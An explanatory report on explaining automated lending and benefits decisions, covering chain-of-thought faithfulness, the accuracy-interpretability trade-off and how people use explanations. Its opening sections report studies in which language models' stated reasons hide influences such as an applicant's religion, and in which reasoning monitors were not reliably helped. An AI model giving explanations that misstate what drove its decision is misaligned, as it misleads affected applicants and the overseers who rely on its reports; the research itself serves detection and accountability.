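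Where the information appears also matters. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as their politics, either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool, such as emails. All 15 models were less likely to record in their reasoning a decision to follow the preference when it came from the tool, or when they had to infer it. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably help. A lender's model would typically get its information from retrieved files, although the experiment concerned opinions, not credit decisions.

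In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models pairs of invented loan applications that differed in one respect. One pair differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one application and rejected the other, and its reasoning cited religion in neither case. The rejection described the applicant's ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable problem, while the approval said creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio, an inconsistency that an applicant who read only the rejection could not have noticed.

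Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. When changing the applicant's religion reversed the decision, only 12.4% of its responses cited religion as a reason. Two of Google's Gemma models favoured applications written in a formal tone, and their responses usually didn't mention this either. These effects are small and most decisions didn't depend on them, but the applicants they affect are the ones who need an accurate explanation. Grok 4.1 Fast's responses mentioned such characteristics far more often and sometimes described them as irrelevant, a claim that can only be checked by testing.

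The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne and colleagues, who used the prediction test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted what it would say about a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

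gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation reduces the observer's errors by 30% (0.06 ÷ 0.20). Explanations from the 18 models reduced errors by between 11% and 37%. Each model's explanations of its own answers were also slightly more useful than other models' explanations of the same answers, which suggests that models have some access to their own workings.

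But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one dilemma given to GPT-5.2, for instance, a car would kill four men if it drove on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to drive on, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve.

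There is less public evidence about the newest models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. It also found that OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra suggested the model's reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some situations.

### Letting the model write its own reasons

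These results support using a language model's stated reasons as clues, but not sending them to people unchecked. Even the better models in the prediction test gave highly misleading explanations about 6% of the time. At that rate, a lender that refused 10,000 people would send about 600 letters that would mislead a careful reader, and neither the lender nor the reader could tell which ones by reading them. EU law requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", and US credit law requires the factors "actually considered". A lender that copies the model's reasons into its letters doesn't know whether it is complying with either.

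*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* compares the model's stated reasons with an attribution. This comparison can reveal that something is wrong, but not always what, because the attribution has the weaknesses described above. The lender is in a better position if a separate model makes the decision and the language model only puts that model's figures into words, because the lender can then check the text against the figures.

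### Ways to make an explanation checkable

The most direct remedy is an interpretable model, because the lender can then give the applicant all her points and the threshold without having to choose a reference. Bordt and colleagues regard such models as the only solution for anyone who wants the organisation to have no discretion over its explanations.

Organisations can also record what happened at each stage of a decision. In the lender's case, the record would contain the data it retrieved, the version of the model, the score, the threshold and any change the loan officer made. The ICO already recommends such an audit trail. A record lets someone rerun the decision later on the same data, though it doesn't explain why an opaque model produced a particular score. The lender could go further by using a language model only to extract facts, such as the number of missed payments, from documents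 and applying the scorecard to those facts. The language model could still misread a bank statement, but the mistake would appear in the record as a wrong number that the applicant could dispute.

Tests with altered inputs work even if nobody understands the model. The lender can check the letter it is about to send by changing two missed payments to one and seeing whether the decision changes. With a language model, it would have to repeat the test, since the same file can produce different answers. Arcuschin and colleagues look for patterns across many applicants by counting how many decisions change in each direction when one fact changes. If the fact has no influence, chance should produce about as many changes one way as the other. They checked their method by instructing a model to favour or disfavour certain applicants and hide it, and the method detected 85% of these hidden biases.

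Such tests find only the influences that a person or a program checks for. It can also be hard to change only one fact. A new name, for example, might suggest a different sex, ethnicity and age.

The applicant can't run these tests herself, but a regulator or court can if it has the power to demand the model and the records. The EU's procedure for trade secrets lets it examine them without disclosing them to her. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with this much access should test the decisions directly instead of the explanations. That makes sense for finding out whether a lender discriminates, but it wouldn't tell the applicant whether her own letter was true. To check that, the examiner would also have to rerun her file with the changes the letter mentions and with some it leaves out.

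## Does making a system explainable make it less accurate?

Making a system explainable can make it less accurate, depending on the method. A lender that keeps its opaque model and explains the results afterwards, with SHAP or counterfactuals, makes the same decisions as before, so its accuracy doesn't change. However, the explanations may misrepresent how the model reached its decisions. A lender that uses only interpretable models has fewer to choose from, and the best of those may make more mistakes than the best opaque one.

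The claimed trade-off applies only when developers restrict themselves to interpretable models. Its size is the difference between the lowest error rate that an interpretable model can achieve on a task and the lowest that any model can achieve. Nobody can try every possible model, so researchers estimate this difference by comparing the best interpretable model they have found with the best model they have found of any kind.

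### Where the idea came from

The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 that accuracy and simplicity conflict in prediction. The idea became widespread after 2016, when DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, announced a programme on explainable AI. Its announcement ranked types of model by performance and explainability in a chart. Neural networks were top for performance and bottom for explainability, while decision trees were near the bottom for performance and near the top for explainability. DARPA wanted methods that would improve explainability while keeping performance high.

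Rudin objects that the chart had no data behind it and no units on its axes. She also thinks it is misleading to compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a neural network from 2018, because methods for building interpretable models have improved too. In her experience, simple and complex models perform about equally well when the inputs are already meaningful facts, such as income or missed payments. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its formula is secret and may use more than 130 facts, but three short rules about age, sex and past offences predict rearrest about as accurately.

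In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO publicly challenged researchers to predict whether applicants would repay a home equity credit line, and to explain the predictions. Rudin's team, in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), observed that most methods perform almost equally well on data of this kind, so it built an interpretable model. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes an even simpler entry, which consisted of two rules with three conditions each. It was right in 72% of cases, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. That small loss of accuracy means about 2,800 errors per 10,000 applicants instead of 2,600.

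### A pneumonia model that had learned the wrong lesson

In the 1990s, US researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a rule-based model trained on the same records learned the rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records because hospitals had sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. Following the rule and sending them home would have put them in danger. The researchers expected the neural network to have learned the same pattern and couldn't tell what other patterns it contained, so they decided against using it on patients.

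Rich Caruana, who had trained the network, returned to the problem with colleagues in 2015, using an additive model. Such a model gives each fact its own curve and adds up the results:

score = starting points + f₁(income) + f₂(missed payments) + f₃(years at address)

The invented lender's scorecard is the simplest case because every curve is a straight line. In a more flexible additive model, the points for income might level off at £60,000. Some versions also include terms for pairs of facts, such as the 30-point penalty for missed payments combined with a short time at an address. People can still see each fact's effect, although *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) cautions that this is true only if the model is simple enough, and that the effects are harder to read when there are more than two possible outcomes.

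Caruana's additive model showed the effect of asthma, so doctors could correct it. The model was also slightly more accurate than a random forest, an opaque model that combines many decision trees. Its AUC was about 0.858, against 0.846 for the random forest. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

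The asthma pattern improved the models' accuracy on past records but would have made them dangerous in use. Tests on past records can therefore overstate any model's accuracy, and a misleading pattern like this is much easier to find in an interpretable model.

### Why a simple model is often among the best

Lesia Semenova, Cynthia Rudin and Ronald Parr offer a mathematical explanation for why the trade-off is often small. They consider all the models of a given type, F, and collect those whose error L is within a small margin θ of the best model's:

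Rashomon set = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ }

The Rashomon set, the group of models that perform nearly as well as the best one, is named after the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. If the set is large, it probably includes a simple model, even if the search for the best model produced a complicated one. In experiments on many standard datasets, different learning methods performed about equally well when the set made up a relatively large share of all the models considered. This supports the argument but doesn't guarantee a good simple model for any particular task.

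The invented scorecard shows how such sets arise. If the lender took off 45 points for each missed payment instead of 40, an applicant with two missed payments would lose another 10 points. The decision would change only for those who had scored between 400 and 409. Some of these changes would correct mistakes and others would create them, so the total number of errors would hardly change. Many other small adjustments would have similarly little effect on accuracy, so the lender could choose from thousands of scorecards that are about equally accurate.

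When outcomes are hard to predict, more models are about equally accurate. Whether a borrower repays depends partly on later events, such as illness or redundancy, that aren't on the application form. A complex model can't predict these from the form any better than a simple one can. Complexity can improve accuracy more when the facts nearly determine the answer, as when software recognises a face in a clear photograph.

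Two equally accurate scorecards can give different results for the same applicant, so a low error rate doesn't explain why the lender used the one that led it to refuse her.

### Comparisons on tables of data

Most lending and benefits data come as tables, with a row for each person and a column for each fact. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by Hand that, in early comparisons on such data, simple models often had more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023) reports a test on nearly 100 datasets, in which a more explainable model could replace an opaque one without loss of accuracy about 70% of the time.

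*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) examined two public policy tasks. One was to predict which Portuguese students would fail, using 1,044 records, so that schools could offer them tutoring. The other was to predict which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, using 21,613 records, so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect. The researchers assumed that schools could tutor only a quarter of the students and assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses. They therefore measured precision, the share of correct predictions among the quarter of cases the model ranked highest, as well as overall accuracy.

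| Model | Students: accuracy | Students: precision in top quarter | Houses: accuracy | Houses: precision in top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best opaque model | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Best interpretable model | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The models performed almost equally well except in choosing houses to inspect. If assessors visited 1,000 houses flagged by each model, about 850 of the opaque model's choices would be correct, compared with 780 of the interpretable model's. The size of the trade-off can therefore depend on how an organisation uses the predictions, even with the same data and models.

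Bell and colleagues also tested whether people understood the interpretable models better. For each task they recruited 168 people who worked in education or property, and asked them to predict a model's output and name its most important input. Participants did no better with interpretable models than with opaque ones. Many who saw a decision tree assumed that its first question was the most important input, which wasn't always true. However, everyone received a list of the inputs that mattered most overall, which made the opaque models easier to understand. For a refused applicant, the main advantage of an interpretable model is that its stated reasons are exact, and the test didn't measure this.

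Several newer comparisons include the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that learns its curves by combining many small decision trees. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reported an average AUC of 0.908 for the EBM on 24 real datasets, against 0.909 for LightGBM, a leading opaque model. Across all 40 datasets in that study, some artificial, two more compact interpretable models trailed the leaders by 0.006 to 0.014. Making a model short enough for an applicant to follow may therefore reduce accuracy more than making it readable for an engineer.

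The simplest models can be much less accurate than opaque ones. *XNNTab* (2025) compared a weighted sum of the inputs with XGBoost, an opaque model, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score. The weighted sum scored 0.782 to XGBoost's 0.815 on one dataset, but only 0.358 to XGBoost's 0.974 on another. Obster found that more interpretable models tended to predict less well on bicycle traffic data from four cities.

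### The newest opaque models

The strongest evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and explainability for data in tables is recent and comes from tabular foundation models. These models learn from huge numbers of tables, often artificial ones, before they are given an organisation's data. A lender can then give such a model its past cases and a new application and get a prediction without training its own model, but it has no formula to inspect.

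*TabArena* (2025) introduced a continuously updated benchmark of the same name, which ranks models on 51 datasets. It uses Elo ratings, best known from chess, with a standard random forest fixed at 1,000 (*Lost in Aggregation*, 2026). A second measure, improvability, is how much lower the best model's error was than the given model's on each dataset, averaged over all datasets. The figures below come from *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), and the last column converts improvability into a rough error level.

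| Model | Kind | Elo | Improvability | Rough error, if the best model's is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Opaque foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% | 105 |
| XGBoost, tuned | Opaque | 1,336 | 18.1% | 122 |
| EBM, tuned | Interpretable | 1,220 | 21.2% | 127 |
| Linear model, tuned | Interpretable | 949 | 34.6% | 153 |

The EBM's error was about 4% higher than XGBoost's, which fits the earlier studies, but about 21% higher than Kumo-Tabular's. Based on Elo ratings, the EBM would be expected to beat XGBoost on about one dataset in three, and Kumo-Tabular on about one in 70. Opaque models have improved quickly. The improvability of the leading model of June 2025 rose from 6.4% at the time to 15.1% in the 2026 figures, because better models had overtaken it. Anyone who cites older studies to show that interpretable models are just as accurate is relying on comparisons with opaque models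 that are no longer the best.

For yes-or-no predictions, TabArena measures error as 1 minus the AUC, so these percentages don't translate directly into wrong decisions. If the EBM had an AUC of 0.85 on some task, a gap of this size would put Kumo-Tabular's at about 0.88. TabArena also tests models on cases similar to those they were trained on, so its results don't show which would be most accurate in a recession.

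The average also doesn't show that on some tasks no model does meaningfully better than a simple one. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an EBM scored 0.8430, against 0.8439 for the opaque model CatBoost and 0.8440 for TabICL, a tabular foundation model. But TabICL is one of the older foundation models, and its TabArena rating is only slightly above the EBM's. A lender would have to run the comparison on its own data. Researchers are also trying to combine foundation models with interpretable ones. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) mentions GAMformer, a foundation model that produces the curves of an additive model in a single pass.

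### Images, speech and language

For images, speech and text, no fully interpretable model is nearly as accurate as the best opaque ones. In a table, income means the same thing in every row, but a single pixel in a scan means almost nothing by itself, because a tumour can appear anywhere and in many shapes. A model has to combine pixels into edges, edges into shapes and shapes into objects, using millions of adjustable numbers. The meaning of a word also depends on the words around it, as with "missed" in "missed payment" and "missed the bus".

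Rudin's group has built image models that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, and can show, for instance, which photograph contains a similar bird's head. On some tasks these models are almost as accurate as ordinary neural networks. But they still use a neural network to measure the similarity, so a person can see which example the model matched but not why.

An organisation that wants software to transcribe calls or answer customers' questions therefore has no interpretable model to use instead. It can use an opaque model, give the work to people, or limit the opaque model to a step that someone can check. Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* argues more broadly that opaque models will often be more useful in key areas of policy, because so many influences interact in those areas. Bell and colleagues' results suggest that this claim is too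 general, at least for data in tables.

### When errors can be put right

Suppose a lender makes 100,000 decisions. An opaque model would get 10,000 of them wrong, and an interpretable model would get 11,000 wrong. With the interpretable model, applicants receive exact reasons, and some use them to get mistakes reversed. If the lender corrects 1,000 of the 11,000 errors, or about 9%, both systems leave 10,000 wrong decisions in place. If it corrects more, the interpretable model leaves fewer wrong decisions than the opaque one, despite being less accurate at first.

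This calculation assumes that nobody corrects any of the opaque model's errors, that reviews never turn a right decision into a wrong one, that all errors do equal harm, and that corrections come in time to be useful. The first assumption is the most doubtful. An applicant who sees her data can spot a wrongly recorded missed payment whichever model the lender uses. If c is the share of errors that the lender corrects under each system, the interpretable model comes out ahead when

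11,000 × (1 − c for interpretable) < 10,000 × (1 − c for opaque)

| Situation | Corrections needed to break even |
|---|---|
| Nobody corrects the opaque model's errors | 1,000 of 11,000 (9%) |
| The lender also corrects 5% of the opaque model's errors | 1,500 of 11,000 (14%) |
| The interpretable model makes 12,000 errors, and nobody corrects the opaque model's | 2,000 of 12,000 (17%) |
| Half of the 11,000 errors are loans that the lender should have refused | 1,000 of 5,500 wrong refusals (18%) |

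The last row matters because people don't challenge a mistake in their favour. If 30% of wrongly refused applicants challenged the decision and 60% of them succeeded, the lender would correct 990 errors and fall just short of breaking even. The case for accepting a less accurate model therefore depends heavily on how many people challenge decisions, and on whether the interpretable model's explanations help them more than an opaque model's would.

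### What the public prefers

In February 2019, two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that made them less accurate. Each jury's 18 members heard from experts and deliberated for five days. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports how the jurors chose among three imaginary systems.

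| Scenario | Full explanation, less accurate than a human expert | Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | No explanation, more accurate than an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Choosing job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Predicting reoffending | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical scenarios, jurors wanted the system that would save the most lives. One said of kidney matching, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won", though a patient who keeps being passed over might want to know why. In the hiring scenario, jurors thought an explanation would help applicants do better next time, and they saw less need for accuracy because there was rarely a single best candidate. In the reoffending scenario, they worried about biased data and wanted people to be able to challenge it.

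The loan applicant's position is closest to the job applicant's, since both can change something and apply again. But the juries didn't consider lending, and 36 people are too few to represent the country. Manchester's jury split evenly over recruitment, while 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose the system with a partial explanation. The medical scenarios also included witnesses who spoke for patients, whereas the other two scenarios had recruiters and criminal justice experts instead of the people affected.

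*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people. Representative samples in the US and UK rated the importance of understandable AI at about 3.7 out of 5, and higher when the stakes were high or the system was sharing out something scarce. When people had to choose between an understandable system and an accurate one, they leaned towards accuracy on average. They leaned further that way when the stakes were high, even though those were also the cases in which they had most wanted explanations. In the largest study, however, the difference between high and low stakes was very small.

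These participants set a slider between a completely accurate but unexplainable AI and a completely explainable one that was not accurate at all, a choice few organisations face. Nobody mentioned that an explanation might help to correct a mistake, and the instructions defined accuracy in terms of making fewer mistakes, which the researchers say may have made accuracy more attractive.

People answered differently when a survey asked about AI in general. In that survey of about 4,000 British adults, published by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in 2023, only about one in ten put the most accurate decision ahead of an explanation. Most of the others wanted explanations always or in some circumstances, or wanted humans to make the decisions. They weren't weighing a specific risk such as a missed stroke. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that the rules should vary by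 field, and the difference between the medical and non-medical votes in their study supports that.

### Money, delay and forgone uses

The cost of extra errors doesn't fall equally on everyone. Suppose 500 of the interpretable model's 1,000 extra errors are loans that go unpaid, at £2,000 each. The lender loses £1 million and recovers none of it when refused applicants successfully challenge their decisions. The lender may therefore prefer the opaque model even if the interpretable one leaves fewer people with a wrong decision.

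Interpretable models may also take more computing and expert knowledge to build, as Rudin accepts. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce very compact models took much longer to train. They call this an "interpretability tax". No method was reliably best at sorting cases into two groups, so an organisation may have to try several. Once built, however, an interpretable model can take far less computing to run. In the cardiovascular study, the EBM scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL needed more than 19 minutes on specialised chips.

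Delay matters most where a system has to act quickly. A hospital should treat a stroke patient immediately and can give a written explanation later. For a loan, most of the delay comes from human reviews, which the lender has to staff whichever model it uses.

A ban on opaque models would also mean giving up some uses of AI altogether. For reading scans, for example, there may be no interpretable model to switch to. How many errors a ban adds depends on what replaces the opaque model. If loan officers working alone would make 13,000 errors, replacing the opaque model with them adds 3,000, whereas replacing it with the interpretable model adds 1,000.

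Rudin suggests a narrower rule, under which organisations couldn't use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable one existed. A milder version would only make them report how well interpretable models perform on the same task. Either rule would need someone independent to check the comparison, because an organisation that wanted to keep its opaque model could compare it with a weak interpretable one. On TabArena, choosing a linear model instead of an EBM would make the apparent loss of accuracy from using an interpretable model about twice as large.

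## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

A true explanation may still fail to help a refused applicant. She might misread it, accept a wrong decision because it came with reasons, or never act on it. Researchers have often tested whether people understand explanations, and whether explanations make them trust the system more or consider its decisions fairer. They know much less about whether explanations lead to more appeals, or to more successful ones. Most of the experiments use online volunteers who imagine a decision or advise on someone else's, rather than people who have just been turned down for a loan.

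### Understanding

People usually understand what an explanation states, but they often draw further conclusions that it doesn't support. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) tested this in *Explanation Navigator* with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. The explanations were of a model's scores for customers who wanted a higher credit card limit. Some participants saw feature attributions, and others saw curves showing how a customer's score would change as one fact changed. Everyone then answered ten questions. The explanation answered only four, so the right response to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

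People who saw attributions with no further help got 68% of the answerable questions right, but recognised only 29% of the unanswerable ones. With the curves, they recognised 16%.

Interviews with nine other people showed how the mistakes arise. Four of them assumed that a fact's share of the score showed what would happen if the fact changed. One said of three facts with negative shares that "their values were low and we need to increase them". Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows that the shares alone can't establish what effect a change would have. Seven of the nine also thought that the facts in a counterfactual were the ones that had mattered most. The invented applicant could wrongly conclude that her income had mattered most if her letter said only that £7,500 more would have got her the loan.

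Showing the nine people several kinds of explanation side by side didn't reliably correct them, because they tended to pick a favourite and interpret the others in terms of it. A chatbot that pointed out what an explanation couldn't show, and then supplied one that could, worked better. In the main experiment, people who had practised with this chatbot and then took the test without it recognised 66% of the unanswerable questions about attributions and 61% of those about curves. People who had practised with a version that only pointed out the limits recognised 50% and 34%. Everyone in these groups had to ask at least ten questions, which few refused applicants would do unprompted.

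Seeing how a model works can make its mistakes harder to notice. In four experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Everyone got the same predictions, but only some could see the formula. Those who saw a formula with two inputs were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but they were no more likely to follow it when that would have improved their estimates. A few flats had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced these much too high. People who could see the formula corrected these errors less than people who couldn't.

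The likely cause was too much information, because the difference almost disappeared when a note pointed out that the flat was unusual. A letter that sets out the lender's whole calculation might likewise distract the applicant from a wrong figure in it. She knows her own payment record much better than the participants knew the New York property market, but the lender could still help by telling her which facts to check.

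People also overestimate how much they have understood. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes an earlier study by Chromik and colleagues in which people who received partial explanations thought they understood the system well, then lowered their ratings after taking a test on it. Applicants who read a clear letter don't take a test, so they may not notice what they have misunderstood.

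### Perceived fairness

*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three studies of how the style of an explanation affects how just people think a decision is. One style describes a similar case, such as an earlier borrower with two missed payments who didn't repay, and another is the counterfactual. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of the research, reports that participants who saw several styles judged the similar-case style less fair, especially compared with the counterfactual. But when participants saw only one style, differences between the situations masked any effect of the explanation. A refused applicant gets one letter, so the style of explanation may make little difference to how fair she thinks the decision is.

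Explanations have mixed effects on perceived fairness. According to *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), they narrow the gap in perceived fairness between automated and human decisions. In a study described in the 2021 review, explanations made a distribution seem fairer when they helped people see that it was equal, and less fair when they helped people see that it was unequal.

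That is how explanations ought to work. If the invented lender's letters convinced everyone that the scorecard was fair, including people it treated unfairly, the letters would do harm. High fairness ratings are therefore a poor goal for an organisation that writes explanations.

In an experiment with 267 people, a team including Murray-Rust, Tintarev and Bozzon tested the effects of explanations and the chance to contest separately. Explanations made people feel better informed, while the chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer. The team found no evidence that human oversight affected either perception. A lender that wants applicants to accept its procedure as fair therefore can't rely only on a well-written letter explaining the decision.

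### Trust, deserved or not

An empty explanation can satisfy people as much as a useful one. Shymanski and colleagues asked 189 Americans to choose the best age for imaginary people to start claiming a state pension. During practice, a third got no explanations, a third got useful ones, and a third got empty ones that only restated what they already knew. In a later test without help, the people who had received useful explanations made smaller errors than those who had received empty ones, and earned larger bonuses than both other groups. But the two groups that had received explanations were equally satisfied with them. In an earlier study of a system that recommended healthy choices, Eiband and colleagues found that empty explanations increased trust as much as real ones.

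A lender that surveys customers about its refusal letters would therefore learn little about whether the letters work. It would need to test whether readers can use them, for example to find a factual error.

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, which means that explainability accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. Some experiments find no increase in trust. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations never raised the trust that people reported, and they lowered it for a system that was right 97% of the time.

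These figures don't show whether people trust a system when they should. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people who judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Each participant made a decision, saw the advice of an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and could then change their decision. Some saw only the advice, while others could also look up explanations on a dashboard or in a chat. One chat offered a fixed menu of questions, and another used a language model to answer questions that participants wrote themselves.

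| What participants saw | Final decisions that agreed with the AI | Switched to the AI when it was right and they were wrong | Kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | Final decisions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 74% | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Advice and dashboard | 86% | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Advice and menu-based chat | 89% | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Advice and language model | 89% | 48% | 11% | 63% |

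Explanations made people agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, so their decisions were not significantly more accurate. The group that talked to the language model was the worst at resisting bad advice and at identifying which facts had most influenced the AI's advice, yet it rated the explanations about as clear and useful as the other groups did. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) summarises an earlier study of over 1,500 people, which also found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's decisions, including wrong ones.

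The participants in He and colleagues' experiment were in the position of the loan officer, not the applicant. The results are a warning about human review, because an officer who reads a fluent explanation of the score of 370 may be less likely to overrule it. The experiment did not test whether explanations make refused applicants accept wrong decisions. Unlike the participants, an applicant has a reason to look for mistakes, but an explanation could still persuade her.

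Staff may also prefer not to see explanations. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had people act as lenders. When explanations revealed that the AI marked down women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided the explanations. A lender that wants its officers to catch discrimination should therefore show them the explanations automatically.

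### Contesting the decision

In interviews for *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), people described explanations as a way to find errors, such as wrong data behind a poor credit score, and to prepare an appeal. There is still little field evidence on whether they would do so in practice. Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, observed that most studies had examined explanations without considering people's right to contest decisions. A convincing trial would randomly assign real refused applicants to receive different letters, then count how many in each group appealed and how many won. Without such results, nobody can say whether successful appeals would make up for the extra errors of a less accurate model.

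*A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024), one of the few field studies of lay people, examines a tool for detecting cyberattacks. It reports that some users avoided false alarms because they read the tool's charts correctly. But they often misread a gauge, and many looked at a notification's type without considering its message. According to the paper, researchers may overestimate how willing or able ordinary people are to use such tools.

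The usual explanations may also give people little basis for challenging a decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors are of limited value because they can reveal errors in how a model treats similar cases without giving sufficient grounds to overturn the decision being challenged. It identifies three better grounds: a wrong fact on file, important evidence that the system ignored, and disagreement between equally good models.

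For example, if the applicant missed both payments while she was in hospital, the sentence "With one missed payment, you would have scored 410" draws her attention to the right fact, but not to the argument that could win her appeal. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) makes a similar point, that an error can come from outside the model's internal logic. It adds that people can use information that isn't strictly an explanation, such as how uncertain the model was about their case.

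Legal experts have also found fault with standard explanations. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), they assessed explanations of a credit decision with the GDPR in mind and found them hard to understand and lacking in information. An explanation that legal experts find hard to understand is unlikely to help an applicant exercise her rights.

### Getting a different decision

US lawmakers expected that requiring lenders to give reasons for refusing credit would teach people how to improve their position. Barocas and colleagues quote the legislative history, which predicts a "pervasive and valuable educational benefit". But a true reason doesn't always help the person who receives it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing in the United States. The family has assets over the $100,000 limit and owns a home it could live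 in, and either fact is enough for a refusal. A language model's explanation mentions only the assets, so the family could bring them below the limit, apply again and be refused because of the home.

Arunkumar V tested 20 language models on seven sets of rules, including those for food assistance, public housing and student aid. When a refusal had more than one independent reason, the worst model named enough facts to make a different result possible in 23% of its explanations, and the best did so in 99%. The leading commercial models achieved 92% or more, but most of the stronger models tested fell below 80% on refusals with four or more such reasons. Checking whether the stated reasons were correct did almost nothing to detect the failures. Asking the model to list every reason helped, as did having a strong language model judge whether acting on the explanation would work. No real applicants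 took part, so the percentages measure how often following an explanation could have changed the result, not what people would have done.

The refusal letter by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that Van den Bulck and colleagues reproduce has a related weakness. It advises the applicant to ask for a shorter loan of about 18 months without saying whether that would be enough for approval.

### Designing a better notice

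Putting the most important information first has some support. In 2021 a UK government project asked members of the public what they wanted to know about algorithms in public services. Data in government's *What is our new algorithmic transparency standard* (2021) reports that the project recommended two tiers, the first with only basic information for non-experts. Participants expected to see the first tier before or while they dealt with the algorithm, and to find the second easily if they wanted it, according to Computer Weekly's *CDEI UK public wants clear algorithmic transparency policies*. These preferences don't prove that layering works, but they fit the evidence on information overload, including a 2018 experiment with 100 people in which longer explanations slowed them down and left them less satisfied.

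In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than attributions, and not detailed enough, although researchers often praise them for their simplicity. Giving a range instead of a single figure may help, according to *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), an online study of 236 people. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) cites evidence that people prefer tailored advice to generic advice. A lender that gives a counterfactual should also list the facts it used, so that the applicant doesn't mistake the easiest change for the main reason.

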